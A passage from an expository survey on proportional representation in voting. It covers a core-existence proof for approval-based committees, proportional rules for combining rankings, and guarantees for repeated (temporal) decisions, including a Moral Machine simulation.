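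*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, September 2026) proved that the core is never empty and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a committee in it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the new voting rule and the main proof in a long interactive session with the researchers, who were initially looking for an approximate result. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem.

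#### Four conditions on payments

The proof gives each voter one unit of money. Voters pay for winners they approve and keep the rest as a *reserve*. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet four conditions:

1. Each voter's payments and reserve add up to one unit.
2. A voter's reserve is at least as large as their payment to any one winner.
3. The supporters of each losing candidate have less than n/k in reserve between them.
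4. No winner receives more than n/k.

PAV's committee in the 50-voter election meets all four conditions. Each voter pays a quarter of a unit to each of three winners and keeps a quarter. Candidate a receives 20 quarters, exactly the quota of five, and the supporters of h have only 2.5 units in reserve. No payments can meet the conditions for the committee without g, i and m. Conditions 1 and 2 force voters of type 3, who have three approved winners, to keep at least a quarter, and voters of type 4, who have two, to keep at least a third. All 20 of these voters approve g, so g's supporters have at least 5.8 units in reserve, which breaks condition 3.

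To see why the conditions rule out blocking, suppose that a coalition can afford an alternative set that every member strictly prefers. Let each member pay for the candidates they approve in that set, paying the same as before for those already on the committee and an amount equal to their reserve for each new one. Each member approves more candidates in the alternative than on the committee, so they can match every approved winner they would lose with a new candidate and have at least one new candidate left over. By condition 2, they pay at least as much for each matched candidate as they did for the one it replaces. They also pay an amount equal to their reserve for the leftover candidate. By condition 1, each member's payments then total at least one unit, so the coalition pays at least as many units as it has members.

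But the candidates in the alternative cannot receive that much, because those already on the committee receive at most n/k each by condition 4, and the new ones receive less than n/k each by condition 3. Their total is therefore less than n/k times the number of candidates. So the coalition has fewer members than it needs to be entitled to the set, which contradicts the assumption.

#### Harmonic entropy

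It remains to show that suitable payments exist for some committee. A PAV committee always meets the first three conditions if each voter divides their unit equally among their approved winners and their reserve. In the 18-seat example, however, voters 1 and 2 would each pay 1/11 to every shared winner. Each of those winners would receive 2/11, more than the quota of 1/6, so condition 4 fails.

Becker and colleagues therefore choose the committee and the payments together. They score each voter by *harmonic entropy*, which measures how evenly the voter's unit is divided. If there are d equal amounts, the value is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), the same as the voter's PAV score. If the amounts are unequal, they trim the largest ones to a common level and use what they remove to form one new amount at that level. They repeat this until all the amounts are equal. The value is then the harmonic sum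 for the final number of amounts, minus the largest amount before each step.

In the 18-seat example, condition 4 limits voters 1 and 2 to paying 1/12 each per shared winner, which leaves each with a reserve of 1/6. One step reduces the reserve to 1/12 and creates a new amount of 1/12, so each of them now has 12 equal amounts and a value of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11 − 1/6, or about 2.85. With voter 3's value added, the total for PAV's committee is 8.42. The committee that gives voters 1 and 2 everything they approve, and voter 3 six winners, has a higher total of 8.49 and is in the core. However, its PAV score is also 8.49, which is lower than the 8.58 for PAV's committee.

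The *harmonic entropy rule* selects the committee with the highest total when payments must meet conditions 1, 2 and 4. Condition 3 then follows from a swap like the one in the EJR proof. If the supporters of a loser had at least n/k in reserve, adding that candidate would raise the total by at least n/k, because trimming a supporter's payments to create a new one raises their harmonic entropy by exactly their reserve. The enlarged committee has k + 1 members and the voters have n units, so even after voters spend as much of their reserves as condition 4 allows, some member receives at most n/(k+1). Removing that member lowers the total by at most n/(k+1), which is less than n/k. The swap would therefore increase the total, which is impossible because it was already the highest.

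The same argument makes the algorithm possible. Finding the highest total is NP-hard, but a committee is in the core if no single swap can raise its total by much. The algorithm starts with any committee and makes swaps that raise the total by at least a fixed amount. Since the total has an upper limit, the algorithm makes at most 644 swaps for ten seats, however many voters there are. The theorem also holds for the smaller *Droop quota*, n/(k+1), so the safety margin Berker and colleagues found exists in every election.

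### Where the guarantees run out

The theorem depends on approval ballots, which treat all of a voter's approved candidates as equally valuable. Peters and colleagues show that the core can be empty without this assumption. In their example, six voters fill three seats, so any two voters are entitled to one seat. The voters form two groups of three, and each group cares only about its own three candidates. In the first group, voter 1 likes x best and then y, voter 2 likes y best and then z, and voter 3 likes z best and then x. The other group has the same pattern. Since there are only three seats, one group gets at most one. If the first group has only x, voters 2 and 3 can object because both prefer z and together they are entitled to a seat. By symmetry, two voters can also object if the group has only y or only z.

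*Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends harmonic entropy to candidates with unequal values and costs. Voters rate each candidate from 0 to 1, and every coalition that can afford an alternative contains someone who would gain less than one point from it. With approval ballots, this guarantee is the ordinary core because gains are whole numbers, but with finer ratings it is weaker. In the six-voter example, it allows a committee that voters 2 and 3 would both like to change, because voter 2 would gain less than one point from z.

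Unequal costs also undermine PAV, as an example from Peters and colleagues shows. A town has $90,000 to spend. Its 60,000 residents on the left side support three projects costing $20,000 each, and the 30,000 on the right side support one that costs more than $30,000. The town can afford either all three left-side projects or two of them and the right-side project. PAV picks the second option, by 120,000 points to 110,000, even though the left side has two-thirds of the residents and two-thirds of the budget would pay for all three of its projects. Equal Shares funds all three because its payments take account of prices. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) adapts PJR, EJR and FJR to unequal costs by letting a group claim any set of projects whose share of the budget is no larger than the group's share of the voters. Other versions of these criteria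 apply to series of decisions, to rankings and to small sets of statements.

Even with equal costs and approval ballots, EJR, FJR and the core often protect only one member of a group. Lackner and Skowron show why a stronger guarantee can be impossible. Suppose 12 voters fill three seats, so four voters are entitled to one seat. Voters 1 to 4 agree on a, voters 4 to 7 on b, voters 7 to 10 on c, and voters 10, 11, 12 and 1 on d. Giving every group an average of one approved winner per member would require all four candidates to win, but there are only three seats. If a, b and c win, voters 11 and 12 have no approved winner, but the committee is still in the core.

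Larger groups have better protection. Becker and colleagues show that if a committee meets the first three payment conditions, the members of any group worth ℓ seats who all approve the same losing candidate also approve at least ℓ − 1 winners on average. The guaranteed average is nine winners for such a group worth ten seats, but zero for one worth a single seat.

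## Combining rankings so that each keeps its share of agreement

A hiring committee often needs a full ranking of the applicants, because its first choice may turn the job down. The usual measure of satisfaction is then pairwise agreement. With m applicants, a type with share α is entitled to agreement on α × m(m−1)/2 pairs, rounded down.

A rule cannot allocate pairwise comparisons independently, as it might allocate seats, because an outcome that ranks a above b and b above c must also rank a above c, regardless of who disagrees.

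### Why standard rules ignore the 49%

The *Kemeny rule* chooses the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs of items, on average. The *Borda rule* gives an item one point each time a voter ranks it above another item, then orders the items by their total points.

Suppose 51% of voters rank five items a, b, c, d, e and the other 49% rank them in reverse. There are ten pairs of items, so, rounding down, the majority is entitled to agreement on five and the minority on four. If the outcome agrees with the majority on k pairs, the average disagreement is 0.51(10 − k) + 0.49k = 5.1 − 0.02k, which is lowest when k is ten. Minimizing average disagreement therefore gives the majority's ranking, which agrees with the minority on no pairs. Borda gives the same ranking, because the average scores from a to e are 2.04, 2.02, 2.00, 1.98 and 1.96.

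This can be the right result when the rankings are estimates of one true order. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) point out in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* that the Kemeny rule in that case finds the most likely order under a standard model of errors. But if a hotel website used the rule, someone who asked it to weight price at 60%, reviews at 30% and location at 10% would get a list sorted by price alone.

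### Three axioms for rankings

Lederer defines three fairness axioms that adapt justified representation (JR) and its proportional version (PJR) from committee elections:

- *Unanimous JR*: every type entitled to at least one pair agrees with the outcome on at least one.
- *Unanimous PJR*: every type gets its full entitlement, rounded down.
- *Strong PJR*: for any group of types with a combined share of α, there are at least α × m(m−1)/2 pairs, rounded down, on which the outcome agrees with at least one type in the group.

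In Lederer's example, type 1 has 50% of the weight and ranks five items a, b, c, d, e. Type 2 has 40% and ranks them d, e, a, b, c. Type 3 has 10% and ranks them e, d, c, b, a.

| Outcome | Type 1 (due 5) | Type 2 (due 4) | Type 3 (due 1) | Types 1 and 2 jointly (due 9) | Strongest axiom met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | none |
| a, b, c, e, d | 9 | 3 | 1 | 9 | unanimous JR |
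| a, c, e, d, b | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | unanimous PJR |
| a, d, e, b, c | 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 | strong PJR |

The first outcome copies type 1's ranking, which is the reverse of type 3's, so it agrees with type 3 on no pair. The second swaps d and e, which gives type 3 the one pair it is owed but leaves type 2 one pair below its minimum. The third meets every type's minimum, but it ranks c above b and e above d, which types 1 and 2 both oppose even though they hold 90% of the weight together. The fourth has no pairs that both types oppose, but it agrees more with type 2 than with the larger type 1. The axioms allow this because they only set minimums.

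Those minimums can be very low. In another of Lederer's examples, six equally large types all put d fourth and e last, and differ only in how they order a, b and c. Each type is entitled to agreement on one pair, and they all rank d above e. The outcome d, e, a, b, c therefore satisfies unanimous PJR, even though it starts with the two items everyone likes least.

### Squaring the disagreements

In 1959, John Kemeny proposed a second rule alongside the one now named after him. This *Squared Kemeny rule* squares each type's number of disagreements before averaging, so a type's tenth disagreement adds much more than its first. In the 51/49 example, the rule minimises 0.51(10 − k)² + 0.49k². The minimum is at k = 5.1, which rounds to 5, so each side gets five pairs.

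With only two types, the rule always divides the disputed pairs in proportion to the types' shares, up to rounding. Lederer and colleagues illustrate this with six hotels in New Haven, whose rankings by price and by user score disagree on ten pairs. If price has a weight of 70%, the combined ranking follows the price ranking on seven of those pairs and the score ranking on three. Dividing the disputed pairs proportionally is a stricter requirement than unanimous PJR, which also counts undisputed pairs towards what a type has received.

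With more types, the rule can leave one with nothing. Lederer gives this profile:

| Share | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10% | a, b, c, d, e |
| 30% | a, e, d, c, b |
| 30% | b, e, d, c, a |
| 30% | c, d, e, b, a |

Squared Kemeny chooses e, d, c, b, a, the exact reverse of the first ranking. Moving a up one place would give the 10% type agreement on one pair, its proportional share. That type's squared disagreement would fall from 100 to 81, lowering the average by 1.9, and the second type's would fall from 16 to 9, lowering it by another 2.1. But squared disagreement for each of the last two types would rise from 9 to 16, adding 4.2 in total. The average would therefore rise from 20.2 to 20.4.

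The shortfall can also be larger. Lederer proves that for any number of items m from five upwards, there is a profile on which a type entitled to agreement on m/5 pairs gets none, so the combined ranking is the reverse of its own. With 50 items, that type is entitled to ten pairs and has less than 1% of the weight. Lederer and colleagues calculate that with six items, a reversal can happen to a type with about 17% of the weight, and they show that it can never happen to a type with more than half.

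Squared Kemeny is also hard to compute, even with four equally weighted rankings. It still matters because, as Baharav and colleagues show, it behaves on large batches like the angular mean, a way of averaging scoring vectors.

### Proportional Sequential Borda

Lederer's *Proportional Sequential Borda rule* (PSB) fills the ranking from the top and charges types for the places that benefit them:

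1. Each type starts with a budget of α × m(m−1)/2, its entitlement before rounding.
2. The remaining items get Borda scores, with each type weighted by the money it has left. The item with the highest score takes the next place.
3. The price of the place is the number of other items still unranked. The types split this price in proportion to their contributions to the winner's score, except that a type with too little money pays what it has.
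4. The winner drops out of every ranking, and the procedure repeats from step 2.

In Lederer's 60/40 example, type 1 ranks five items a, b, c, d, e and type 2 ranks them d, e, a, c, b. Type 1 has a budget of six units and type 2 has four. Item a scores 6 × 4 = 24 points from type 1 and 4 × 2 = 8 from type 2. Its total of 32 is the highest, so a comes first. Its price is four units, and type 1 pays three quarters of that.

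| Place | Item | Price | Type 1 pays | Type 2 pays | Budgets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | d | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 and 0.75 |
| 3 | b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 4 | e | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 and 0 |
| 5 | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 and 0 |

The outcome agrees with type 1 on seven pairs and with type 2 on six, more than the six and four they are entitled to. Both totals include the three pairs that the two types rank the same way. On the seven pairs they rank differently, the outcome matches type 1 on four and type 2 on three.

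#### Why the payments guarantee each type its share

No type pays more units for a place than the number of pairs it gains. Suppose a type has b units left and r items besides the winner are still unranked. The type's favourite among the remaining items scores at least b × r, so the winner scores at least that much. If the type ranks the winner above u of the other items, it contributes b × u points to the winner's score. It therefore pays at most r × (b × u)/(b × r) = u units, and it gains exactly u pairs because the outcome now places the winner above those u items.

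The types also spend almost all their money. The prices and the budgets both add up to m(m−1)/2. The winner in each round scores at least the average for the remaining items, which is r²(r+1)/4 as long as the types have paid every price in full so far. So a type's part of the price is at most 4/(r+1) of its remaining budget, which it can afford whenever r is three or more. Money can go unspent only in the last few rounds, and Lederer shows that at most 0.75 units are left over in total.

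A type entitled to ℓ pairs starts with at least ℓ units, so it pays at least ℓ − 0.75. It agrees with the outcome on at least as many pairs as the units it pays. The number of pairs it agrees on is a whole number, so it is at least ℓ, as unanimous PJR requires.

The payments also rule out the absurd outcome that put d and e first. Everyone ranks e last, so nobody would pay for its place, and at least three of the ten units would be left over.

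### Groups of similar rankings

PSB guarantees each type its share of agreement but can charge a group of types too much. Suppose two types with 35% each rank five items b, c, a, d, e and c, b, a, d, e, while two types with 15% each rank them a, d, e, b, c and a, d, e, c, b. Items a, b and c tie for first place, and a wins the tie-break. The two larger types pay about 1.08 units each. Both gain the same two pairs, a over d and a over e, so as a group they pay about 2.15 units for two pairs.

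This kind of overpayment can cause a violation of strong PJR. In a 26-item profile that Lederer checked by computer, four types are jointly entitled to 293 of the 325 pairs. They pay about 22.1 units for 21 pairs in the first round and end up with 292 pairs, one fewer than their entitlement.

The *Flow-adjusting Borda rule* selects items in the same way but charges for each pair separately. Each pair costs one unit, and only types that agree with it may contribute. The rule finds the payments by solving a maximum-flow problem from types to the pairs they support, with a limit of one unit per pair. In the example with four types, each type now pays one unit for a's place. The larger types save 0.08 units each, so c comes third instead of d. Strong PJR follows by the same reasoning as before, because a group can no longer pay for more pairs than its members support between them, and at most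 0.75 units go unspent.

Strong PJR counts a pair for the group if even one member agrees with it, so individual members may still agree with the outcome on few pairs. Lederer therefore also proves that, under either rule, the members of any group with a combined share of α agree with the outcome on an average of at least (α/4) × m(m−1)/2 − 3/16 pairs.

The group guarantees matter most when rankings are similar but rarely identical, as might happen with the 404 people in the kidney exchange data. If no two of them ranked 20 items the same way, unanimous PJR would guarantee them nothing, because 1/404 of the 190 pairs rounds down to zero. If 200 of them nearly agreed, the average bound would guarantee them an average of about 23 pairs each, and strong PJR would guarantee them 94 pairs jointly.

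The factor of a quarter comes from a worst case in which a group spends all its money on the last places, where each placement settles few pairs. Some loss is unavoidable. If half the voters submit a ranking and the other half submit its reverse, every outcome agrees with the voters on exactly half the pairs on average, so no rule can guarantee the whole population more than half. Lederer's bound guarantees it about a quarter. The corresponding bound for Squared Kemeny gives no guarantee to groups with a quarter of the weight or less.

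### The top of the ranking

Lederer calls the reliance on pairwise agreement perhaps the biggest restriction of the approach, because first place often matters more than the other positions. In hiring, for instance, only the top applicant may get the job.

Suppose 70% of voters rank seven items from a to g and 30% rank them from g to a. The minority is entitled to agree with the outcome on six of the 21 pairs. PSB returns a, b, g, c, f, d, e, which puts the minority's favourite, g, third. Lederer notes that a version of PSB that fills the ranking from the bottom up has the same guarantees. That version returns c, d, b, e, a, f, g. Both rankings agree with the majority on 15 pairs and with the minority on six, but the second puts g last.

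One remedy is to give more weight to pairs near the top. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) uses a distance under which swapping the first two universities in a list matters more than swapping those at ranks 99 and 100. A criterion could then entitle each type to its share of the total weight. However, somebody would have to choose the weights, and Lederer's proofs cover only unweighted pairs.

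Another remedy is to require that the first k places form a proportional committee for every k. *Proportional Rankings* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea for approval ballots. *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) achieves it for ranked ballots with a criterion called *proportionality for solid coalitions* (PSC). A group of voters is a solid coalition for a set of items if they all rank those items above everything else. The stricter version of PSC, which uses the Droop quota, requires that if more than ℓ/(k+1) of the voters form a solid coalition for a set, the first k places include at least ℓ items from that set, or all of them if the set has fewer than ℓ.

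In the seven-item example, the majority has more than half the voters, so a must come first. It also has more than two-thirds, so b must come second. The minority has more than a quarter, so g must be in the first three. Continuing this reasoning leaves only the ranking a, b, g, c, d, f, e. That ranking agrees with the minority on only five pairs, not the six that unanimous PJR requires, so no ranking of these items satisfies both this version of PSC and unanimous PJR.

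The conflict is limited, because a bound by Aziz and colleagues implies that under this version of PSC, a type falls short of its unrounded entitlement by at most (1 − α)m/2 pairs. With 100 items to rank, a type with 30% of the weight is entitled to 1,485 pairs and falls short by at most 35. Designers who care mainly about the top of the list would probably accept that loss.

One can build such a ranking from the bottom up by applying a suitable committee rule repeatedly. The rule first elects all but one of the items, and the item left out takes last place. It then elects all but one of the remaining items, and so on. PSC is fragile because a coalition stops being solid if a single member ranks one outside item too high. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) addresses this with a criterion under which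 each such outside item reduces the coalition's guaranteed places by at most one, and gives efficient rules that satisfy it.

Stronger requirements on every initial segment of a ranking can contradict each other. Aziz and colleagues consider four voters who have different first choices but all rank d second. If only the first two places count, at least two voters miss their first choice, so d should be included as the item they share. If the first four places count, the four first choices should fill them. No ranking can do both, because putting d in the first two places leaves only three of the first four for the voters' first choices.

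If only first place counts, a single ranking cannot give a 30% minority any share of it. The alternatives are to make the decision repeatedly or to keep several rankings, as Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, so that the minority's favourite can sometimes come first.

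## Fair shares over a series of separate decisions

A group that decides repeatedly can give a minority its first choice some of the time. Suppose that in each of T rounds, n voters approve some of the available options and one option wins. Options and ballots may change between rounds, and an option that stays available can win again. As before, a voter's satisfaction is the number of decisions they approve. Unlike in a committee election, voters who lose one round cannot make up for it by getting two winners in the next.

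### Guarantees for individuals

Martin Lackner introduced this model in 2020 as *perpetual voting*, and later work often calls it *temporal voting*. Lackner was mainly concerned with individuals. If colleagues keep choosing a meeting time by majority, the same person may have to compromise every week and may eventually stop taking part. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, study three requirements:

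- *Bounded dry spells*: the number of rounds that anyone can lose in a row has a limit, which depends only on the number of voters.
- *Independence of uncontroversial decisions*: adding a round in which everyone agrees on one option leaves all the other decisions unchanged.
- *Simple proportionality*: if n voters each approve a single option, and the ballots stay the same for n rounds, each option wins as many rounds as it has supporters.

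*Perpetual Reset* is a simple rule that limits how many rounds in a row a voter can lose. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and in each round the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. Voters who approved the winner then go back to 1, while everyone else's weight rises by 1. With ten voters, the longest possible losing streak is 17 rounds.

Under this rule, a group's share of the decisions may not reflect its size. With the 60 voters who always want yes and the 40 who always want no, the 60 win the first round by 60 to 40. The 40 then have a weight of 2 each and win the second round by 80 to 60. The two sides alternate from then on, so each wins half the decisions, as under max-min.

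*Perpetual PAV*, a round-by-round version of proportional approval voting, gives a voter with w past wins a weight of 1/(w + 1). It satisfies simple proportionality, but a voter who wins many early rounds can then lose for an unlimited time. Lackner and Maly show that this can happen under every rule whose weights depend only on the number of past wins. Perpetual PAV also violates the second requirement, because it counts undisputed decisions towards what a voter has received. Perpetual Consensus meets all three requirements, but its weights are harder to calculate and explain.

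### Guarantees for groups

A limit on dry spells gives 40 like-minded people no more than it gives one person. Chandak and colleagues instead define their axioms for any group of voters. A group *agrees* in a round if there is at least one option that all its members approve. If the group's share of the voters is α and it agrees in a fraction β of the T rounds, it can claim α × β × T decisions, rounded down. For example, a group that makes up a quarter of the voters and agrees in 12 rounds can claim three decisions. These can fall in any round, including one in which the group disagrees.

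Four axioms use this entitlement:

- *PJR* requires at least one member to approve the winner in that many rounds, though it may be a different member each time.
- *EJR* requires a single member to approve that many winners.
- *Weak PJR* and *weak EJR* require the same, but only for groups that agree in every round.

These names come from the 2025 version of the paper. The earlier version called the weak axioms PJR and EJR, and called the other two strong PJR and strong EJR.

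The full version of the eight-round example used earlier to explain satisfaction has four voters. As before, voter 1 always approves a and b, and voter 2 always approves a and c. Voters 3 and 4 approve only d in the first six rounds. In the last two, voter 3 approves only e and voter 4 approves only f.

Voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate and agree in all eight rounds, so they can claim four decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree in six rounds and can claim three. Each voter also counts as a group of one and can claim two.

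| Decisions in order | Decisions approved by voters 1 to 4 | Axioms met |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a | 8, 8, 0, 0 | none |
| b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f | 2, 2, 3, 3 | weak PJR, PJR |
| d, d, a, a, a, a, a, a | 6, 6, 2, 2 | weak PJR, weak EJR |
| d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a | 4, 4, 4, 4 | all four |

In the second sequence, voters 1 and 2 each approve only two winners, which violates weak EJR. The third sequence gives voters 3 and 4 what each can claim alone, but not the three decisions they can claim together. This shortfall does not violate weak EJR, because the two voters disagree in the last two rounds.

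A more generous guarantee, under which a group's claim would not shrink when it agrees less often, may seem fairer but cannot always be met. It would give any tenth of the voters one decision in ten, even if they agree only once. A simplified version of a counterexample by Chandak and colleagues shows how this can fail. Suppose 100 voters make ten decisions. In the first round, every possible set of ten voters has an option that only they approve. In the other nine rounds, each voter approves a different option. The first decision satisfies ten voters and the rest satisfy at most nine more, so at least 81 voters get nothing. Any ten of those 81 agreed in the first round, so the guarantee is broken. The example needs many options per round, and the guarantee can be met when there are only two, as in a series of yes/no votes.

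### How much of the future a rule needs

The three main rules for this problem need different amounts of information. An *online* rule uses only past and current ballots. A *semi-online* rule also uses the total number of rounds, and an *offline* rule uses every ballot from the start.

| Rule | Information needed | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | none about the future | yes | yes | no | no |
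| Method of Equal Shares | number of rounds | yes | no | yes | no |
| Proportional approval voting | all ballots | yes | yes | yes | yes |

#### Sequential Phragmén

Edvard Phragmén proposed the method behind *Sequential Phragmén* in 1894 for elections to the Swedish parliament. Each decision adds one unit of *load*, which the winning option's supporters share so that the highest total load among those who take a share is as low as possible. Supporters who already carry more than that level from earlier decisions take none. The option with the lowest such level wins.

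In the eight-round example, a and d tie at first, since either would give two voters half a unit each. Suppose a wins. A second win for a would raise voters 1 and 2 to one unit, while d would raise voters 3 and 4 only to a half, so d wins the second round. If a wins every later tie, the two options alternate through the sixth round, leaving everyone with 1.5 units. In the seventh round, a would raise its two supporters to 2, while e would raise voter 3, its only supporter, to 2.5. So a wins again, and in the last round a, e and f tie. Voters 1 and 2 each approve at least four of the eight decisions, and voters 3 and 4 at least three.

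The proof of PJR uses the same loads. Suppose a group of s voters agrees in k rounds and can claim ℓ decisions, but gets fewer. Its members then carry at most ℓ − 1 units in total. Whenever they agree, they could elect their common option at a level of at most ℓ/s, so the winning option's level is also at most ℓ/s. Each of the n − s outsiders therefore takes on at most ℓ/s units in the rounds where the group agrees and loses. Together they take on at most k − ℓ units in those rounds, because a group that can claim ℓ decisions is large enough that n/s is at most k/ℓ. But the group loses at least k − ℓ + 1 of the rounds in which it agrees, and each loss adds a full unit to the outsiders' loads, which is a contradiction.

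This argument shows how many decisions the group approves collectively, not how many any one member approves. Suppose each of ten voters casts the same ballot in all ten rounds. Three approve a and b, four approve a and c, two approve b and c, and one approves only b. Sequential Phragmén alternates between a and b. Weak EJR requires at least one of the six voters who approve c to approve six decisions, but each approves only five.

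#### Equal Shares and proportional approval voting

The version of Equal Shares for repeated decisions gives each of the n voters one unit of money and sets the price of a decision at n/T, so the number of rounds, T, must be known in advance. It satisfies weak EJR by much the same argument as for committees, but it can deny a fair share to a group that agrees only in the early rounds.

Chandak and colleagues show that Equal Shares can violate PJR, using an example with 100 voters and ten rounds. Seventy voters approve a in the first seven rounds and c in the last three. The other 30 approve b in the first seven rounds, and in the last three each of them approves a different option. A decision costs ten units. Equal Shares chooses a in the first seven rounds because its 70 supporters each pay a seventh of a unit, less than the 30 would each pay for b. The 70 then have no money left. The 30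 still have all of theirs, but none of them can pay ten units alone. The usual methods for filling the last three rounds choose c, so the 30 get nothing, although PJR entitles them to two decisions. Equal Shares satisfies PJR when it can pay for a decision in every round.

PAV can choose the whole sequence at once. This is NP-hard, but a faster version that improves one decision at a time also satisfies EJR. Seeing every ballot before choosing can benefit both the majority and the minority. In another example, seven voters make seven decisions, and five of them always approve b. The other two agree on a in the first two rounds and on nothing afterwards. Sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares choose b five times and then give one round to each of the other two. Choosing a twice and then b five times would give those two voters two decisions each, and the five would still get five.

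Edith Elkind and colleagues proved that no online or semi-online rule can guarantee EJR. According to Borodin and Lueger's *Online Temporal Voting* (2026), it is still unknown whether an online rule can guarantee even weak EJR. Chandak and colleagues show that if one can, then a committee rule can satisfy EJR and also never drop a member when the committee grows. The committee rule would run the online rule repeatedly on the same ballots, deleting each winner from the options, and the first k winners would form the committee of size k. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (2025) calls the compatibility of these two properties a major open problem.

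### Countries as voters in the Moral Machine

Some decisions are too frequent or too urgent for people to vote on. In a *virtual democracy*, a model of each voter's preferences predicts their ballot, and an aggregation rule combines the predictions. Chandak and colleagues tested this with their country models from the Moral Machine survey. In each dilemma, a car could stay in its lane or swerve, and the two choices injured different groups.

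The test covered the 197 countries with more than 100 recorded choices, and each country's model was trained on about 200 choices on average. Each model scores outcomes by features of the people involved, and higher-scoring outcomes are more likely to be chosen. For comparison, the researchers trained a combined model on 100 choices from each country.

The country models mostly agreed about randomly selected outcomes, so the main test used the 500 outcomes, from a pool of 240,000, that the countries ranked most differently. In each of 100 rounds, every country approved its favourite among 100 of these outcomes, and the combined model chose the one it scored highest.

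Chandak and colleagues measured the average fraction of decisions that a country approved, the fraction at the 25th percentile of countries, and the *Gini coefficient*, which is zero when everyone is equally satisfied and rises with inequality. For the four sequences in the earlier table, the Gini coefficient is 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.

In 84% of rounds, the combined model made the same choice as approval voting, which picks the most popular option each time. The two had almost identical results on all three measures. Sequential Phragmén, Equal Shares, PAV and two of Lackner's perpetual rules all had a much lower Gini coefficient and a higher 25th percentile than the combined model, with only slightly lower average satisfaction.

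So training on equal amounts of data from each country did not give the countries proportional influence. The combined model scores each outcome separately, so a country that has lost 50 rounds is no more likely to win the next one.

The test counts a country as satisfied only if its first choice wins. An outcome that every country ranked second out of 100 would therefore count as a complete failure, which could penalise a model that looked for compromises. But the combined model usually chose the most popular first choice, so a preference for compromise explains little of its result. Using the same country models to cast the votes and judge the decisions creates a larger uncertainty, because the measures cannot show whether a model misrepresents its country. The choice to give every country one vote also makes a person in a small country count for more than a person in a large one.

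### The cost in total satisfaction

Choosing the most popular option in every round maximises the total number of approvals, so requiring proportionality can lower that total but never raise it. In *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, Teh (2026) measures the loss by dividing the highest possible total by the highest total among outcomes that satisfy a given proportionality axiom.

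A case built on Teh's construction has 100 voters and 100 rounds. Ten voters always approve a, and each of the other 90 approves only a private option. Choosing a every time produces 1,000 approvals. JR requires one decision for every group entitled to at least one, so each of the 90 must have their option chosen once. That leaves ten rounds for a, and the total falls to 90 + 100 = 190 approvals, less than a fifth of the maximum.

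With 1,000 rounds, JR still requires only 90 for the private options, so the total is 9,190 out of a possible 10,000. Under PJR, each of the 90 voters with a private option can claim ten decisions, and the total falls to 1,900. A longer series therefore shrinks the share of the possible total lost under JR, but not necessarily the share lost under PJR or EJR. Teh proves that the ratio for these axioms can grow with the square root of the number of voters, even when there are several times as many rounds as voters.

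Whether this loss counts against proportionality is debatable. The outcome with the highest total gives everything to a tenth of the voters, only because the others have no preferences in common. Anyone who accepts the case for proportional shares would reject that outcome.

The loss in average satisfaction appears much smaller with real ballots. Chandak and colleagues applied the rules to votes from the 2022 general elections in 41 districts of Shasta County, California, and in 14 Colorado counties. The Shasta districts averaged 32 contests and 1,682 voters each. PAV distributed satisfaction more equally than the method actually used, which picks the most popular option in each contest, and the difference in average satisfaction was almost negligible. These voters had far more in common than the 90 voters in the constructed case.

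### Pretending to lose

Rules that compensate voters for losing give them a reason to pretend they lost. In an example from Borodin and Lueger, three voters all want a in the first round, and each wants a different option in the second. If they vote honestly under Sequential Phragmén, each takes a third of a unit of load in the first round, and the second round is a tie that voter 3 might lose. If voter 3 instead claims to want b in the first round, a still wins, but the other two voters take half a unit each and voter 3 takes none. Voter 3 then wins the second round. Getting a popular option without taking a share of its load in this way is called *free-riding*.

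Borodin and Lueger prove that nobody can gain within a single round by misreporting their approvals under Sequential Phragmén, or under Equal Shares if it leaves unaffordable rounds undecided. Voters can gain only by misreporting now to do better in later rounds, so the problem is less serious if they cannot predict those rounds.

Free-riding can also hurt the voter's allies. Suppose ten voters make 100 decisions, and four of them always agree. PJR entitles the four to 40 decisions. If one of them submits false ballots, the four may no longer count as a group that agrees, and the other three are guaranteed only 30.

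Under *serial dictatorship*, an online rule, voters take turns choosing the winner, so no voter can gain by lying. A group of four among ten voters chooses four winners in every ten rounds. If the series stops partway through a cycle, the group may fall short of PJR, but never by more than four decisions. Borodin and Lueger therefore describe the rule as approaching PJR over a long series. However, each voter can choose an option that nobody else likes. In simulations by Chandak and colleagues, serial dictatorship gave the lowest average satisfaction of any rule they tested.

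It is unclear whether a rule can both fully protect against lying and give an exact guarantee. Chandak and colleagues infer from results on dividing seats among parties that no proportional rule can, while Borodin and Lueger treat this as an unproved conjecture.

### Groups that only partly agree

Under PJR and EJR, a group gets credit only for rounds in which all its members approve the same option. But a group interested in culture may include some people who prefer concerts and others who prefer exhibitions, and a good programme could still give each of them several evenings they enjoy.

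As in committee elections, *full justified representation* (FJR) covers such groups. For any set of rounds, a group is entitled to decide its proportional share, say q rounds. Suppose the group could secure k approved decisions for every member by choosing the winners of q rounds from the set, even the least favourable q. FJR then requires that at least one member approve at least k decisions in the actual outcome. Some sequence of decisions always satisfies FJR, but the known method for finding one searches through groups of voters and takes exponential time.

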